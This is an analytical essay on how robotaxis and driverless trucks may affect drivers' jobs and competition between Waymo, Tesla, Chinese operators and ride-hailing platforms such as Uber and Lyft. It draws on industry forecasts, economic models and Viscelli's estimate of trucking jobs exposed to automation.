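Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana has said that "we haven't eliminated jobs" in the cities where the company has operated for a few years. In *Waymo co-CEO insists its robotaxis aren't eliminating human jobs*, Burleigh (2026) reports that she cited new work for fleet operators, technicians who service the cars, and companies that install charging equipment in city centres. Waymo also pays for technicians' scholarships and has helped a college in the Bronx set up an automotive technology programme.

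These jobs exist, but Mawakana didn't say how many there are. The claim about lost jobs is also of little use for judging the effect on self-employed drivers, whose earnings would fall first. Installing chargers is partly construction work, which slows once a city has enough chargers.

Burleigh cites an estimate by Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, that companies would need 190 workers to build and service every 1,000 autonomous vehicles they deploy each year. At California's rate of about 170 rides per car per week, 1,000 robotaxis provide 170,000 rides a week. If a full-time driver completes two trips an hour over a 40-hour week, the same rides would occupy about 2,100 drivers. The 190 new jobs would offset the lost driving jobs only if no more than about one robotaxi ride in eleven replaced a ride with a human driver.

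The estimate doesn't list cleaners or remote assistants, so it probably understates how many people a robotaxi fleet employs. But it also counts factory workers, who may live far from the city where drivers lose trips, and it depends on companies continuing to add vehicles. The group's total of 114,000 jobs is for 9 million vehicles deployed over 15 years, or about one job for every 79 vehicles. Upkeep will employ some former drivers, but on these numbers it can't absorb most of them.

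### What happened to telephone operators

The automation of telephone operating shows how differently newcomers and existing workers can fare. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced most local operators in over half of the US telephone network, usually switching a smaller city to dial telephones all at once. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares cities that switched with similar ones that hadn't. It also uses family trees to follow individual women between censuses, even when marriage changed their names.

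After a switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80%. Operating had provided about 2% of young women's jobs, and a larger share of their first jobs. Yet the share of young women in work didn't fall in later years. Many became typists and secretaries, at similar wages, while others took lower-paid work in restaurants. Much of the secretarial growth came in industries that hadn't employed such workers before. The adjustment went less well in manufacturing cities and in places the Great Depression had hit hard.

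Women who were already operators did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working at all than operators in cities that hadn't switched, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Automation reduced the chance of still being an operator by about 5 percentage points for women aged 16 to 20, but by 12 to 14 points for those over 25. A government survey from the time traced 78 displaced operators after a year. The telephone company had rehired 18 and other employers had hired 33, while about a third had found work with neither.

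Trucking will probably change more gradually than a city's telephone exchange did, so carriers could make more of the cuts by not replacing drivers who leave. But most telephone operators were young women who would soon have left the job anyway, while the average American truck driver is middle-aged. Truckers therefore more closely resemble the older operators, who had the most to lose. A school leaver can train for something other than trucking, but a driver laid off at 50 has less time to recover the lost earnings.

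## The case that owners of driverless fleets will displace ride-hailing platforms

People who expect the owners of driverless fleets to win think that if robotaxis take a large share of rides, most of the money that now goes to drivers and platforms will go to integrated firms. These firms develop the driving system, control the cars and depots, and sell rides through their own apps. Waymo comes closest to this model. In their view, Uber and Lyft would lose most of their market because they own few cars and depend on other companies for the software.

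### What an integrated firm gains

The largest gain for owners of driverless fleets is the pay that would otherwise go to drivers. *Analyzing the impact of AI on profit pools* (Chang, Sheridan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Goldman Sachs' investor clients, puts US spending on human-driven ride-hail trips at about $64 billion in 2025. It estimates that drivers kept 40 to 50% of that, or about $30 billion, after costs such as insurance and fuel.

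An integrated firm also keeps the platform's part of the fare. Lyft promises its drivers at least 70% of what riders pay each week, after outside fees such as commercial insurance. Suppose a rider pays $20 and those fees take $4. The driver gets at least $11.20, which also has to cover the car and fuel, and Lyft keeps at most $4.80. An integrated firm gets the whole $16 but must pay for the car, charging, cleaning and remote assistance. If these cost $8 a trip, the firm can cut the fare to $17 and still have $5 left, slightly more than Lyft keeps from the $20 fare.

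Owning the cars also lets the firm control the quality of the ride. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' *Robotaxi on the Road* (2026), a study by Boston Consulting Group (BCG), 84% of Chinese riders complained about unpleasant interiors in taxis and ride-hail cars, 66% complained about drivers' attitudes and 61% about unsafe driving. Of the 210 people who tried a robotaxi for the first time, 51% preferred to ride without a driver and 15% preferred to have one. But riders rated robotaxis lower for coverage and waiting times, and the researchers waited about 11 minutes on average for their own test rides.

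Development costs also favour large fleets. If a driving system costs $1 billion a year to develop, that comes to about $5 a mile at Waymo's present four million miles a week, but about $1 a mile at five times that mileage. The fleets need not be integrated, however, because a developer could spread the cost just as widely by licensing its software to Uber and others.

A platform that relies on an integrated firm's cars is also vulnerable. Once riders in Austin and Atlanta expect driverless cars from Uber's app, Waymo could demand a larger share of the fare or move the cars to its own app. Chang and colleagues attributed more than 90% of the US robotaxi fleet to Waymo and Tesla, so Uber has few other suppliers for now, though it is trying to find more. Gil (2026) reported in *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi* that Uber planned to deploy at least 20,000 Lucid cars with driving technology from Nuro.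 Chang and colleagues expect companies other than Waymo and Tesla to have over 30% of the fleet by 2030, which would reduce the threat.

### What the forecasts assume

S&P Global, a financial data company, projects that driverless cars will provide roughly 10% of US ride-hail trips by 2030 and reach parity with human drivers around 2041, presumably meaning an equal number of trips, according to Quartz. Quartz also gives a projection, without making its source clear, that robotaxi rides will be more than 60% cheaper than rides with a driver. It puts the median cost of a ride with a driver at $3.25 a mile, so a robotaxi ride would cost less than $1.30 a mile. Quartz doesn't report the assumptions behind any of these figures.

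Removing the driver isn't enough to cut fares by 60%. If drivers keep 40 to 50% of the fare, eliminating their pay cuts the price by half at most, so the rest would have to come from cheaper cars, insurance or overheads. Human drivers would also be unlikely to keep more than half of all trips until 2041 if robotaxis were 60% cheaper, unless robotaxis were scarce. S&P Global (2026) does expect them to remain fairly scarce, with annual sales rising from fewer than 10,000 in 2025 to about 500,000 in 2035, still under 1% of all new cars and other light vehicles. S&P Global (2025) expected sales of 375,000 autonomous vehicles in China alone in 2035.

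Goldman Sachs expects much larger fleets. The world figures below come from its report *Robotaxis Are Forecast to Become a $400 Billion Market in 2035* (2026), the US figures from Chang and colleagues, and the Chinese figures from a news report by Internet Info Agency (2026).

| Robotaxis in service | Starting point | 2030 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 7,000 (2025) | About 1 million | About 6 million |
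| China | 14,000 (2026) | 705,000 | 3.1 million |
| United States | 2,000 (2025) | 62,750 | About 209,000 |

In China, robotaxis would make up 36% of all taxis and other shared cars by 2035. The United States would have only about 3% of the world's robotaxis. Chang and colleagues expect robotaxis to take 5% of human drivers' ride-hail business in the United States and Canada by 2030, or 16% in the worst scenario for the platforms. Neither share would be enough to displace Uber or Lyft by then.

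Their forecast for Waymo requires both more cars and more rides per car. It assumes that about 25,900 US cars will provide 7.1 million rides a week in 2030, or 39 rides per car per day. California's figures for September 2026 work out at about 24 rides per car per day, and at that rate the same fleet would provide only 4.4 million rides a week. The forecast is already too high for 2026. It assumes an average of about 5,100 US cars and 960,000 rides a week, nearly twice as many rides as Waymo provided in October. But if Waymo reaches 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, it will be well ahead of the forecast, which doesn't expect its worldwide fleet to average that many until 2029.

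Goldman Sachs also expects the cost of running an integrated US service to fall below $1 a mile by 2035. Depreciation, the value a car loses as it wears out, would drop from about 35 cents a mile to 14 cents, and each remote assistant would look after 26 cars instead of six. But according to Chang and colleagues, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on shift for more than 3,000 cars in early 2026, or over 40 cars each, though not all the cars were running at once. Waymo has therefore probably already made most of the saving on remote assistants.

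Goldman Sachs's forecasts change quickly. It had earlier expected costs to fall below $1 a mile by 2030, five years sooner than it does now. Yet over a similar period it raised its forecast for the US market in 2030 from $7 billion in June 2025, or about 8% of the ride-hail market (Fortune, 2025), to $19 billion ten months later.

Goldman Sachs's worldwide forecast for 2035 is also unusually high. Morgan Stanley's *Robotaxis Enter the Fast Lane* predicts about 2.5 million robotaxis, and BCG (2026) predicts between 700,000 and 3 million. S&P Global's sales forecast implies about 2.8 million if sales rise by the same number each year and no car goes out of service. Goldman Sachs also has a commercial interest in the industry, since it arranged Waymo's loan in October 2026.

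### Three ways to control a fleet

Waymo owns its cars, Tesla wants to use its customers' cars, and Chinese operators build cheap vehicles specifically for driverless taxi service. The wear per mile in the table is based on a car lasting 400,000 miles, which Chang and colleagues assume for shared driverless cars in one of their scenarios.

| | Waymo | Tesla's plan | Chinese operators |
|---|---|---|---|
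| Who pays for the car | Waymo | The customer who buys it | Mostly the operator |
| Cost per car | $98,000 to $115,000 | About $35,000 | Under $40,000 |
| Wear per mile | 25 to 29 cents | About 9 cents | Under 10 cents |
| Main difficulty | Raising and repaying the money | Removing human supervision | Barriers to selling in the United States |

Until October 2026, Waymo paid for its expansion with money from Alphabet and other investors, including $16 billion raised in February at a valuation of $126 billion, according to its *Accelerating our global growth* (2026). It then took out its first loan, $5 billion from lenders led by Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street. The interest rate is 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Dina's *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’* (2026). On a $100,000 car, that margin alone comes to $5,250 a year,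 or about 60 cents a ride at California's rate of use.

DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*, reported that only some of the loan would go towards the 20,000 cars. That is consistent with the costs in the table, at which another 16,000 cars would come to between $1.6 and $1.8 billion. The per-car range is an estimate for the Chinese-built Zeekr from Herger (2026), *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, which gives no source for it and puts Waymo's older Jaguars at about $200,000 each.

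Waymo buys its cars from other companies and hires contractors to help look after them. Hyundai plans to make "tens of thousands" of cars for it, according to Stumpf. Toyota will build cars in Japan and fit Waymo's equipment in the same plant, with fleet tests there from 2027, according to Waymo (2026). Waymo has hired Moove to look after cars in Phoenix. In June 2026, it also began a multi-year partnership with Element Fleet Management, according to Zulovich's *Element partners with Waymo to scale autonomous mobility* (2026). These contractors let Waymo add depots without hiring all the staff itself, but a ride-hailing platform could hire them too.

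Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants owners to be able to put their own cars to work as robotaxis. Like Uber, Tesla would then have a fleet that others had paid for, but it would also control the software, so the owners presumably couldn't take their cars to a rival app. CoMotion's *If Robotaxis Get This Cheap, Why Own a Car?* calls the idea "likely far-fetched" but describes Tesla's mass production of the vehicles as a major advantage. The low cost in the table is probably an underestimate, because few private cars last 400,000 miles. Owners may also want to use their cars at rush hour, when riders want them too.

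The plan depends on turning a driver-assistance system that a person must supervise into one that needs no supervision. Waymo calls this approach a "false summit" (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*). Waymo isn't neutral, but Wang and colleagues found something similar when they tested leading Chinese driver-assistance systems in Shenzhen's evening rush hour. Every system needed a person to take over at least four times in a 50-minute trip. They didn't test Tesla's system, and Tesla has removed the monitors from some of its cars in Austin.

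Chinese operators have the strongest evidence that cheap cars can make driverless taxis profitable. According to S&P Global, Pony.ai said its newest cars in Guangzhou became profitable across the city two weeks after commercial service began, averaging 23 rides a day each. Waymo's cars in California are about as busy, so high use alone doesn't explain the profit. Profit in one city also may not cover the cost of developing the software. The United States bans Chinese cars with connected or driverless software, and Herger puts the tariff on other Chinese cars at 127.5%. The Chinese operators' cost advantage therefore threatens platforms in China and other countries much more than it threatens Uber's business in the United States.

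### Capital, cities and permits

Critics of the integrated model object that it ties up too much capital. An owner with enough cars for Friday night pays for many of them to sit idle on Tuesday morning, while a platform's drivers stay at home. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Shared Roadways Platforms and Benefits Integrating Autonomous Travel Choices* (2026) predicts that robotaxis and human drivers will coexist for the foreseeable future because their costs differ. Winning riders is expensive too. Uber's accumulated losses peaked at $33 billion in 2022, according to Chang and colleagues, even though it didn't own the cars or have to displace an established app.

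Waymo replies that investors and lenders have already supplied $21 billion in 2026, and that its newer cars cost much less than the old ones. The funding shows that Waymo can raise the money, but not that owning cars is the best use of it. Chang and colleagues expect US robotaxi revenue of $48 billion in 2035. At their assumed gross margin of 30 to 50%, integrated firms would keep $14 to $24 billion after the direct costs of running the service. The researchers also estimate that developers could earn $16 billion by charging other fleet owners for the software on the same miles. Licensing has some costs too, but on these numbers a developer might give up little profit by letting others own the cars. The better argument for owning them is that a firm with its own cars and app doesn't depend on Uber to reach riders.

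Entry is also slow. Waymo announced tests in Austin in August 2023 and didn't open fully to the public there until early 2025. In April 2026 it served 1,215 square miles, less than 5% of the area of the 25 largest US metropolitan areas. Waymo can answer that its expansion is getting faster. In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), about as much as it had added between 2022 and 2024. But covering a larger area with the same number of cars means longer waits. Winning the big cities may also not be enough to displace Uber, since Chang and colleagues report that it gets only about 30% of its US ride bookings from its top 20 markets.

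Permit rules can stop expansion altogether. As of April 2026, Washington, D.C. allowed companies to test driverless cars but not to carry passengers without a human driver. Federal rules also limited each exemption for vehicles without standard controls, such as a steering wheel, to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. Wang and colleagues warn that Chinese operators could fall behind if licensing doesn't speed up, but their market forecast leaves regulation out.

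Integrated firms can reply that permits also protect them from latecomers, including the developers that platforms hope to use as alternative suppliers. A new developer may need years of testing to build the safety record that regulators require. Waymo already has one, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by its own count. But a serious fault in software that every car uses could lead a regulator to suspend the whole fleet. That would leave an integrated firm with no rides to sell, while a platform could keep operating with human drivers.

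## The case that platforms without vehicles will keep the ride market

Human drivers are useful to a platform even when regulators let robotaxis operate, because more drivers work when the pay is good. Uber and Lyft can therefore meet peaks in demand without buying cars. People who expect the platforms to keep the market also point out that platforms already have the riders and would have little capital at stake in a price war.

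The existing apps are far larger than any robotaxi service. Hall (2026), in *Ride-hailing and Urban Transportation*, reports more than 28 billion trips on Uber, Lyft and the Chinese platform Didi in 2024, including deliveries. Waymo provides 500,000 rides a week, or about 26 million a year.

A developer that puts its cars on an established app has riders from the first day. Mid-2025 figures from Truslow and Higgins of the Eno Center for Transportation, whose work Lyft helped pay for, seem to support this. The 100 or so Waymo cars in Austin, which riders could book only through Uber, each provided about 36 rides a day, compared with about 18 in San Francisco and 17 in Los Angeles, where Waymo used its own app. But Austin's fleet was small and new, and a small fleet in a large city is easier to keep busy.

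### How a platform can beat a cheaper rival

*Evolution of Ride Services* (Noh, Tunca and Xu, 2026) uses game theory to study competition between a platform and an integrated robotaxi company. The platform sets a fare and a commission, and drivers decide whether to work for what is left. The robotaxi company has to buy cars before it can offer rides. Riders care about both the fare and the wait.

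Platforms without vehicles have an advantage when fares fall. Suppose competition pushes the fare for a trip from $20 to $14. A platform that used to keep $5 can cut its commission to $1.40, which leaves the driver $12.60 instead of $15, and still collect some revenue on every ride. A robotaxi company whose cars, depots and software cost $15 a ride loses $1 each time, and it would still have most of those costs if it parked the cars. A company that expects this has a reason to buy fewer cars.

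Noh and colleagues found that in many larger markets the platform ends up with more riders, higher profits and shorter waits than the integrated company, even if its costs are higher. It does so while charging higher fares. In an earlier version of the model, from Noh's dissertation, *Evolution and Current Practices of Ride Services*, the platform is better off only when the two compete. When each type of firm has the market to itself, the integrated company makes more profit and keeps riders waiting less, because it controls all its cars centrally. If a robotaxi company drove the platforms out of a city, its lack of flexibility would matter much less.

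Riders don't necessarily gain when a robotaxi company enters the market. Tunca explained in Maryland Smith Research's *Why Uber's Business Model Gives it an Edge Against Robotaxis* (2026) that lower fares attract people who would otherwise have travelled differently, so everyone waits longer. The total number of cars available can even fall. Noh and colleagues found that society as a whole can end up worse off if riders are impatient and the robotaxis are expensive to run.

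The platform loses its advantage if robotaxis become cheap enough. In WTOP's *Should Uber and Lyft drivers worry about robotaxis taking their rides* (2026), Tunca put the threshold at about half the ride-hailing fare and thought robotaxis unlikely to reach it in the next five to ten years. A Goldman Sachs forecast makes that less certain. The bank expects the cost of running a robotaxi service to fall below $1 a mile by 2035, while half of the $3.25 a mile that Quartz gives for a ride with a driver is about $1.63. If the Goldman Sachs figure covers only miles with a passenger, robotaxis could charge half the present fare and make a profit. If it covers every mile driven, and nearly half of those miles are empty, as in California, the cost per paid mile is close to $2, which is more than half the present fare.

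Tunca also makes only the modest claim that Uber and Lyft would survive but make less money. A firm can survive for a long time with a small part of a market it used to dominate. Uber's and Lyft's fees have already fallen by 47% in San Francisco, according to Gridwise, which collects data from drivers.

### Covering the busiest hours

Demand for rides varies through the day, so human drivers have a role even where driverless cars are much cheaper. In an example with invented but plausible numbers, a city needs 1,000 cars during four peak hours and 400 during another twelve. A driverless car costs its owner $120 a day however much it is used, and a human driver with a car costs $25 an hour.

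| Fleet | Driverless cars | Human drivers | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All human | None | $220,000 | $220,000 |
| All driverless | $120,000 for 1,000 cars | None | $120,000 |
| Mixed | $48,000 for 400 cars | $60,000 for 600 drivers at the peaks | $108,000 |

The first 400 cars work 16 hours a day. A human driver would cost $400 for those hours, so a driverless car at $120 a day is much cheaper. The other 600 cars have only four hours of work a day, for which a driver costs $100, so buying driverless cars for that work would waste money. Truslow and Higgins make the same argument when they describe robotaxis as "baseload", a term for power stations that run all the time while others start up when demand peaks.

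Human drivers would lose the peak-hour work too if a driverless car cost less than $100 a day, which is plausible. A $100,000 car written off over five years loses $55 a day in value, and the margin on Waymo's loan would add about $14. That leaves $31 for the rest of the interest, insurance, parking, charging and upkeep. For a $35,000 car, roughly what Tesla's plan assumes, depreciation and the loan margin come to only $24 a day. Drivers might also want more than $25 an hour for only four hours of work a day. At $30 an hour, the mixed fleet costs as much as the all-driverless one.

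Even at the original prices, the example is much better for platforms than for drivers, who work 2,400 hours a day instead of 8,800. But it is good for a platform only if the platform also sells the driverless rides. If Waymo sold those through its own app, Uber would be left with 27% of the hours and would have lost the market by any reasonable definition. The mix also saves too little to give Uber much leverage over a fleet owner. The owner saves $12,000 a day, or 10%, compared with covering the peaks with its own cars, and Uber would want part of that.

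Adding driverless cars to a fleet of human drivers can also make service worse. Castro, Gao and Martin simulated weekday trips in New York between 11 a.m. and 1 p.m., according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Uber's Conundrum*. With 13,000 human drivers, the platform served 93% of ride requests. As driverless cars arrived, the platform tended to give them trips first because it had already paid for them. Drivers earned less, and some left faster than new cars could replace them. The platform could slow their departure by giving them more trips again, but it eventually ran only driverless cars, 9,000 of them, and served 84% of requests. Service fell by about 5% in Times Square and 13% in Stapleton, on Staten Island.

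In *The Impact of Automation on Workers When Workers Are Strategic*, Benjaafar, Wang and Yang (2025) found that under some conditions a platform with driverless cars hires more drivers at higher effective pay, partly because it can use its own cars to influence where drivers wait for trips. The result depends on what the cars cost and which vehicles get the trips first.

### Why cheap driverless cars need not lower fares

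If Waymo and Uber each have their own app, some of the saving from driverless cars is lost. *Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride Hailing* (Lian and van Ryzin, 2025) models a city with a fixed fleet of driverless cars, a flexible pool of human drivers and uncertain demand. It compares four kinds of market, which differ in whether the driverless cars have one owner or many competing owners, and whether they share an app with human drivers or use a separate one.

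| | Shared app | Separate apps |
|---|---|---|
| One owner of driverless cars | Fares fall | Fares can rise above those in an all-human market |
| Many competing owners | Fares fall further | A fall isn't guaranteed |

Fares can rise because a busy app uses its cars more efficiently. Lian and van Ryzin, in *Online appendix for "Capturing the Benefits of Autonomous Vehicles in Ride-Hailing"*, write the number of cars an app needs as n = s + d(t₁ + t₂), where s is the number of cars waiting for a request, d is the number of trips an hour, t₁ is the time to reach the rider and t₂ is the length of the trip. When more cars are waiting, the nearest one is usually closer, so t₁ = a/sʳ, where a and r are constants. The smallest possible fleet is therefore a constant times d^(1/(1+r)), plus t₂ × d. The first part, the cars without a passenger, grows more slowly than the number of trips, so each car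 spends more of its time earning when the app is busier.

Losing riders has the opposite effect. If an app has 1,500 drivers, 900 of whom have a passenger at any moment, and drivers quit if they make less than $24 an hour, a 15-minute trip has to cost $10, excluding the platform's commission. Suppose a robotaxi company with its own app then takes half the riders. With r at 0.4, a value that Lian and van Ryzin used in some of their calculations, the first app needs 450 drivers with passengers and about 366 without. Its drivers now have a passenger 55% of the time instead of 60%, so the trip has to cost about $10.90. If only one company owns robotaxis, it has no competitor with similar costs to undercut it, and it can keep its fleet small enough for fares to stay high.

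The rise in fares depends on drivers leaving readily when pay drops. If most would stay for $20 an hour, fares could fall instead. The rise also depends on more waiting cars shortening pick-up times. When Lian and van Ryzin removed this effect from their model, driverless cars lowered fares in all four markets.

Truslow and Higgins use these results to argue that shared apps should be permanent, which Lyft would also like. Their argument about what is good for riders is reasonable, but it is weak evidence about which firm will prevail. Waymo doesn't have to choose the arrangement with the lowest fares, and the shared app could belong to a company other than Uber or Lyft.

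### Driverless cars can hurt the platforms that use them

Access to driverless cars can lower the profits of competing ride-hailing platforms. *Ride-Hailing Platforms* (Siddiq and Taylor, 2022) models this competition and finds that profits fall when the cars are expensive if the platforms own them, and when the cars are cheap if individuals own them.

Buying a fleet can leave a platform worse off because it commits to the cars before it sets fares. In an earlier version of Siddiq and Taylor's paper, a platform chooses the size of its fleet, and then both platforms set fares and drivers' pay. Once a platform has bought cars, it wants to fill them, so it cuts fares and its rival has to follow. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Robotaxis Aren't Sure Route to Ride-Hailing Profits*, fares can fall by more than the platform saves on drivers, and expensive cars make the loss worse. If individuals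 own the cars, neither platform has paid for a fleet, but if the cars are cheap, a rival can quickly call up many of them and start a price war.

A platform without driverless cars can also benefit when a rival has them. The rival competes harder for riders but needs fewer drivers, so the platform may be able to hire drivers for less. Siddiq and Taylor found that whether the platform benefits depends on how sensitive drivers are to pay compared with how sensitive riders are to fares.

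Siddiq considers partnerships with developers closer to the case where the platform owns the cars, because the partners decide how many to deploy before they know the demand. This should worry Uber's and Lyft's shareholders, because each car costs around $100,000. Tesla's plan is closest to the case where the platform doesn't own the cars, but Tesla also wants to run the app.

The analysis applies to a partnership only if the partners try to maximise their combined profit. Siddiq and Taylor wrote that independent fleet owners with market power would require a different model. Waymo is such an owner, and it bargains with Uber over how to divide the fare.

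### Uber's and Lyft's partners

Waymo has offered its cars on Uber in three cities and has ended or plans to end the arrangement in all of them. The cars left Uber's app in Phoenix after a three-year pilot (Popa, 2026, *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years*). In July 2026 Waymo told Uber that it would launch its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028. Uber's shares fell by more than 4% on the news (Popa, 2026, *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta*).

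Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana explained why Waymo ended its partnership with Uber in a Bloomberg interview quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). Someone who orders an Uber in Austin may or may not get a Waymo, which Mawakana called "a little bit of a crapshoot", and Waymo wants its own relationship with riders. Mawakana said Waymo partnered early on because it lacked scale. The partnership was valuable to Waymo mostly while Waymo was small, so platforms may struggle to keep developers that succeed.

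The two companies have also quarrelled. IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, describes complaints from Waymo about Uber's route planning and the cleanliness of the cars. Uber wrote to Waymo about cars that illegally passed school buses. They want different laws as well. In New Jersey, Uber proposed that human drivers provide at least 85% of the trips on robotaxi platforms during a three-year pilot, which would protect platforms from companies that have only robotaxis. Waymo has supported high permit fees for new driverless operators, which would make it harder for Uber to find other suppliers.

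Uber is for now the only app for booking Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, and it will keep listing them until the agreement ends, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). IT之家 reports that the agreement ends in May 2028. Once exclusivity ends, Uber can also bring other robotaxi companies into both cities. Riders will then be able to choose between Waymo's app and an Uber app with human drivers and other companies' robotaxis, which will test the platforms' case more fairly than anything so far.

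Uber has been signing up partners that can supply driverless cars. Besides its plan with Lucid and Nuro for at least 20,000 cars, it agreed with Zoox to offer rides in Las Vegas in the summer of 2026 and in Los Angeles by mid-2027, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Uber Is Quietly Winning the AV Rideshare Setup*. Zoox had never worked with an outside platform before, but it is keeping its own app, so it can leave as Waymo did. Uber's alliances also cover driverless trucks, delivery robots and drones (Montoro, 2026, *Uber aún está en el negocio de vehículos autónomos al estilo Tesla*). Lyft sometimes plays a different role, as Waymo has used it to help operate its cars.

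The strongest developers are the least likely to stay on the platforms. The investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives' *The Fleet Owners' Push for Aggregating Demand* predicts that Waymo and Tesla will join them only if they fail to attract enough riders on their own. Elon Musk has said that Tesla expects to be "vertically integrated with robotaxi". If the prediction is right, Uber will mostly get the weaker developers, though with several of them competing for places on its app, it would get a better deal than it did from Waymo.

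### The platforms' own spending, and Cruise

Uber and Lyft have both pursued driverless cars of their own. Siddiq and Taylor report that Uber agreed in 2017 to buy 24,000 driverless cars from Volvo and spent $457 million on developing the technology in 2018. Lyft put a tenth of its engineers on its own system, described its driverless plans as "asset intensive", and intended driverless cars to provide most of its trips by 2029. Uber transferred its development unit to Aurora in 2020, and Lyft sold its own to Toyota the following year.

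Uber may be returning to the idea of owning its own cars. When the Phoenix arrangement ended, Washenko (2026) suggested in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix* that Uber might rely on its own robotaxis rather than on outside partners. Buying 20,000 cars at $50,000 each would cost $1 billion, not including depots. An outside investor could pay for some of them but would want a share of the fares. Each car that Uber buys also makes it less like the platform that Noh and colleagues modelled, which can match any fare cut because it has no cars to pay for.

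Owning a robotaxi business can lead to large losses, as General Motors found with Cruise. It financed Cruise, once Waymo's main American rival, and closed the robotaxi business in December 2024. Tunca blames accumulated spending on research and vehicles that the company couldn't recover, as well as technical and regulatory problems. California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

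Cruise is good evidence that the capital risk is real, but it doesn't show that platforms can beat robotaxi companies on price, because it failed before price competition could test that. Much of the money it lost was spent on developing the technology. A platform that buys finished cars avoids that part of the risk, and it can limit its purchases to the number of cars it can keep busy all day. In the peak-demand example, that number is 400, while a company replacing the platform completely would need 1,000.

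## How much long-haul truck driving can be automated

Most plans for driverless trucks automate only the highway part of a trip and leave both ends to people, whereas a robotaxi makes the whole trip by itself. Forecasts of trucking jobs differ first in how much of the work they assume is on the highway. Viscelli counted 294,000 jobs in the United States that were exposed to automation. A later study implies from 30,000 to more than 500,000, depending on where driverless trucks can run and in what weather.

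### One load, hour by hour

Viscelli thought carriers would most likely use driverless trucks between transfer hubs. The table shows the times for a 500-mile load, which is about the average distance for full loads in ordinary enclosed trailers. Viscelli allowed about nine hours for the 450 highway miles. The other times are illustrative.

| Step | Lone driver today | With transfer hubs |
|---|---|---|
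| Wait for the load, do the paperwork, inspect and hook up the trailer | 2 hours | 2 hours, local driver |
| Drive 25 miles to the highway | 1 hour | 1 hour, local driver |
| Move the trailer to a driverless truck, inspect and refuel the truck | None | ½ hour, hub worker |
| Drive 450 miles on the highway | 9 hours | 9 hours, machine |
| Move the trailer to a local truck | None | ½ hour, hub worker |
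| Drive 25 miles to the customer | 1 hour | 1 hour, second local driver |
| Wait, unload, do the paperwork | 2 hours | 2 hours, second local driver |
| **Total human work** | **15 hours** | **7 hours** |

Automation takes over nine of the driver's 15 hours, but the hubs add an hour of work. If the second local driver has no trailer to bring back, the empty return trip adds another hour.

A lone driver can barely finish this load within the 11-hour driving limit, so a driverless truck wouldn't deliver it much sooner. Skipping rest breaks saves time only on longer trips.

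Carriers usually pay long-haul drivers by the mile, so much of their waiting time is unpaid. Viscelli estimated that driving may account for only about half of working time in many of the jobs most exposed to automation. Driverless trucks running between transfer hubs would take over the paid miles and leave the waiting to people, so local drivers would need a different pay system to earn a similar income.

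### The 294,000 jobs

Viscelli looked for parts of the industry with long stretches of highway driving, few other tasks, and companies large enough to buy driverless trucks and learn to run them. That ruled out most local delivery and most specialised freight, such as heavy equipment that a driver has to secure, and left four groups.

| Type of carrier | Exposed jobs | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
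| Full loads, ordinary trailers | 175,000 | $46,641 |
| Full loads, refrigerated trailers | 36,000 | $53,690 |
| Less-than-truckload | 51,000 | $69,208 |
| Parcel | 32,000 | $59,660 |

Less-than-truckload carriers combine several customers' shipments in one trailer and sort them at their own terminals. Their long-haul drivers, like those at parcel companies, do little besides drive between terminals. These 83,000 jobs are among the best in trucking. Many are union jobs, and only about 7% of less-than-truckload drivers leave their company in a year. At large full-load carriers, which account for most of the other 211,000 jobs, annual turnover was 95%.

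Official data don't count drivers this way, so Viscelli estimated the numbers. The 86 largest carriers of ordinary full loads earned $30.5 billion from that work, and dividing this by about $174,000 per driver gives 175,000 drivers. For less-than-truckload carriers, Viscelli assumed that 40% of their 127,000 drivers work between terminals, although the share ranged from about 20% to 45% at different companies. For parcels, Viscelli counted trucks at UPS and FedEx, which would undercount drivers if two share a truck on different shifts.

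The estimate is much more careful than a count of the whole occupation, but it could be too low. It leaves out small carriers because they would struggle to buy driverless trucks. But Viscelli expected them to cut pay, sell up or close once larger rivals had the trucks, so their drivers are also at risk. The estimate also leaves out companies that haul their own goods, such as Walmart, which Viscelli expected to adopt early once trucks could drive themselves from one building to another.

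Viscelli expected more than 100,000 new jobs moving trailers to and from hubs, and many more in home delivery as online shopping grew. Together these could outnumber the jobs lost. But he thought the hub jobs would resemble those of port truckers, who averaged 59 hours a week and earned about $35,000 a year as employees or $28,783 as contractors. At the employee rate, a driver who switched from ordinary full loads to hub work would lose about $11,600 a year, and a less-than-truckload driver would lose about half their pay.

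The comparison with ports is a reasonable warning, since both kinds of work involve short trips, long waits and cheap old trucks. But it may be too pessimistic for drivers who can stay with a unionised employer, because less-than-truckload drivers who worked between terminals earned only about $9,600 more than comparable drivers on local pickup and delivery. Viscelli also described low pay as likely only if governments did nothing, and recommended paying drivers for waiting time and stopping carriers from misclassifying employees as contractors.

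### Why another estimate reaches 500,000

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Carnegie Mellon estimated the share of long-haul drivers' hours, rather than jobs, that driverless trucks could affect. The University of Michigan reported that the share could be up to 94% if the trucks ran across the whole mainland United States in all weather, but about 10% if they ran only in Sun Belt states.

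The researchers used the 2017 federal Commodity Flow Survey, which includes about 1.5 million truck shipments of more than 150 miles. They traced likely routes with Google Maps and classed any stretch with an average speed of at least 50 miles an hour as highway. They then applied the 11-hour driving limit and weighted the sample to represent all such shipments.

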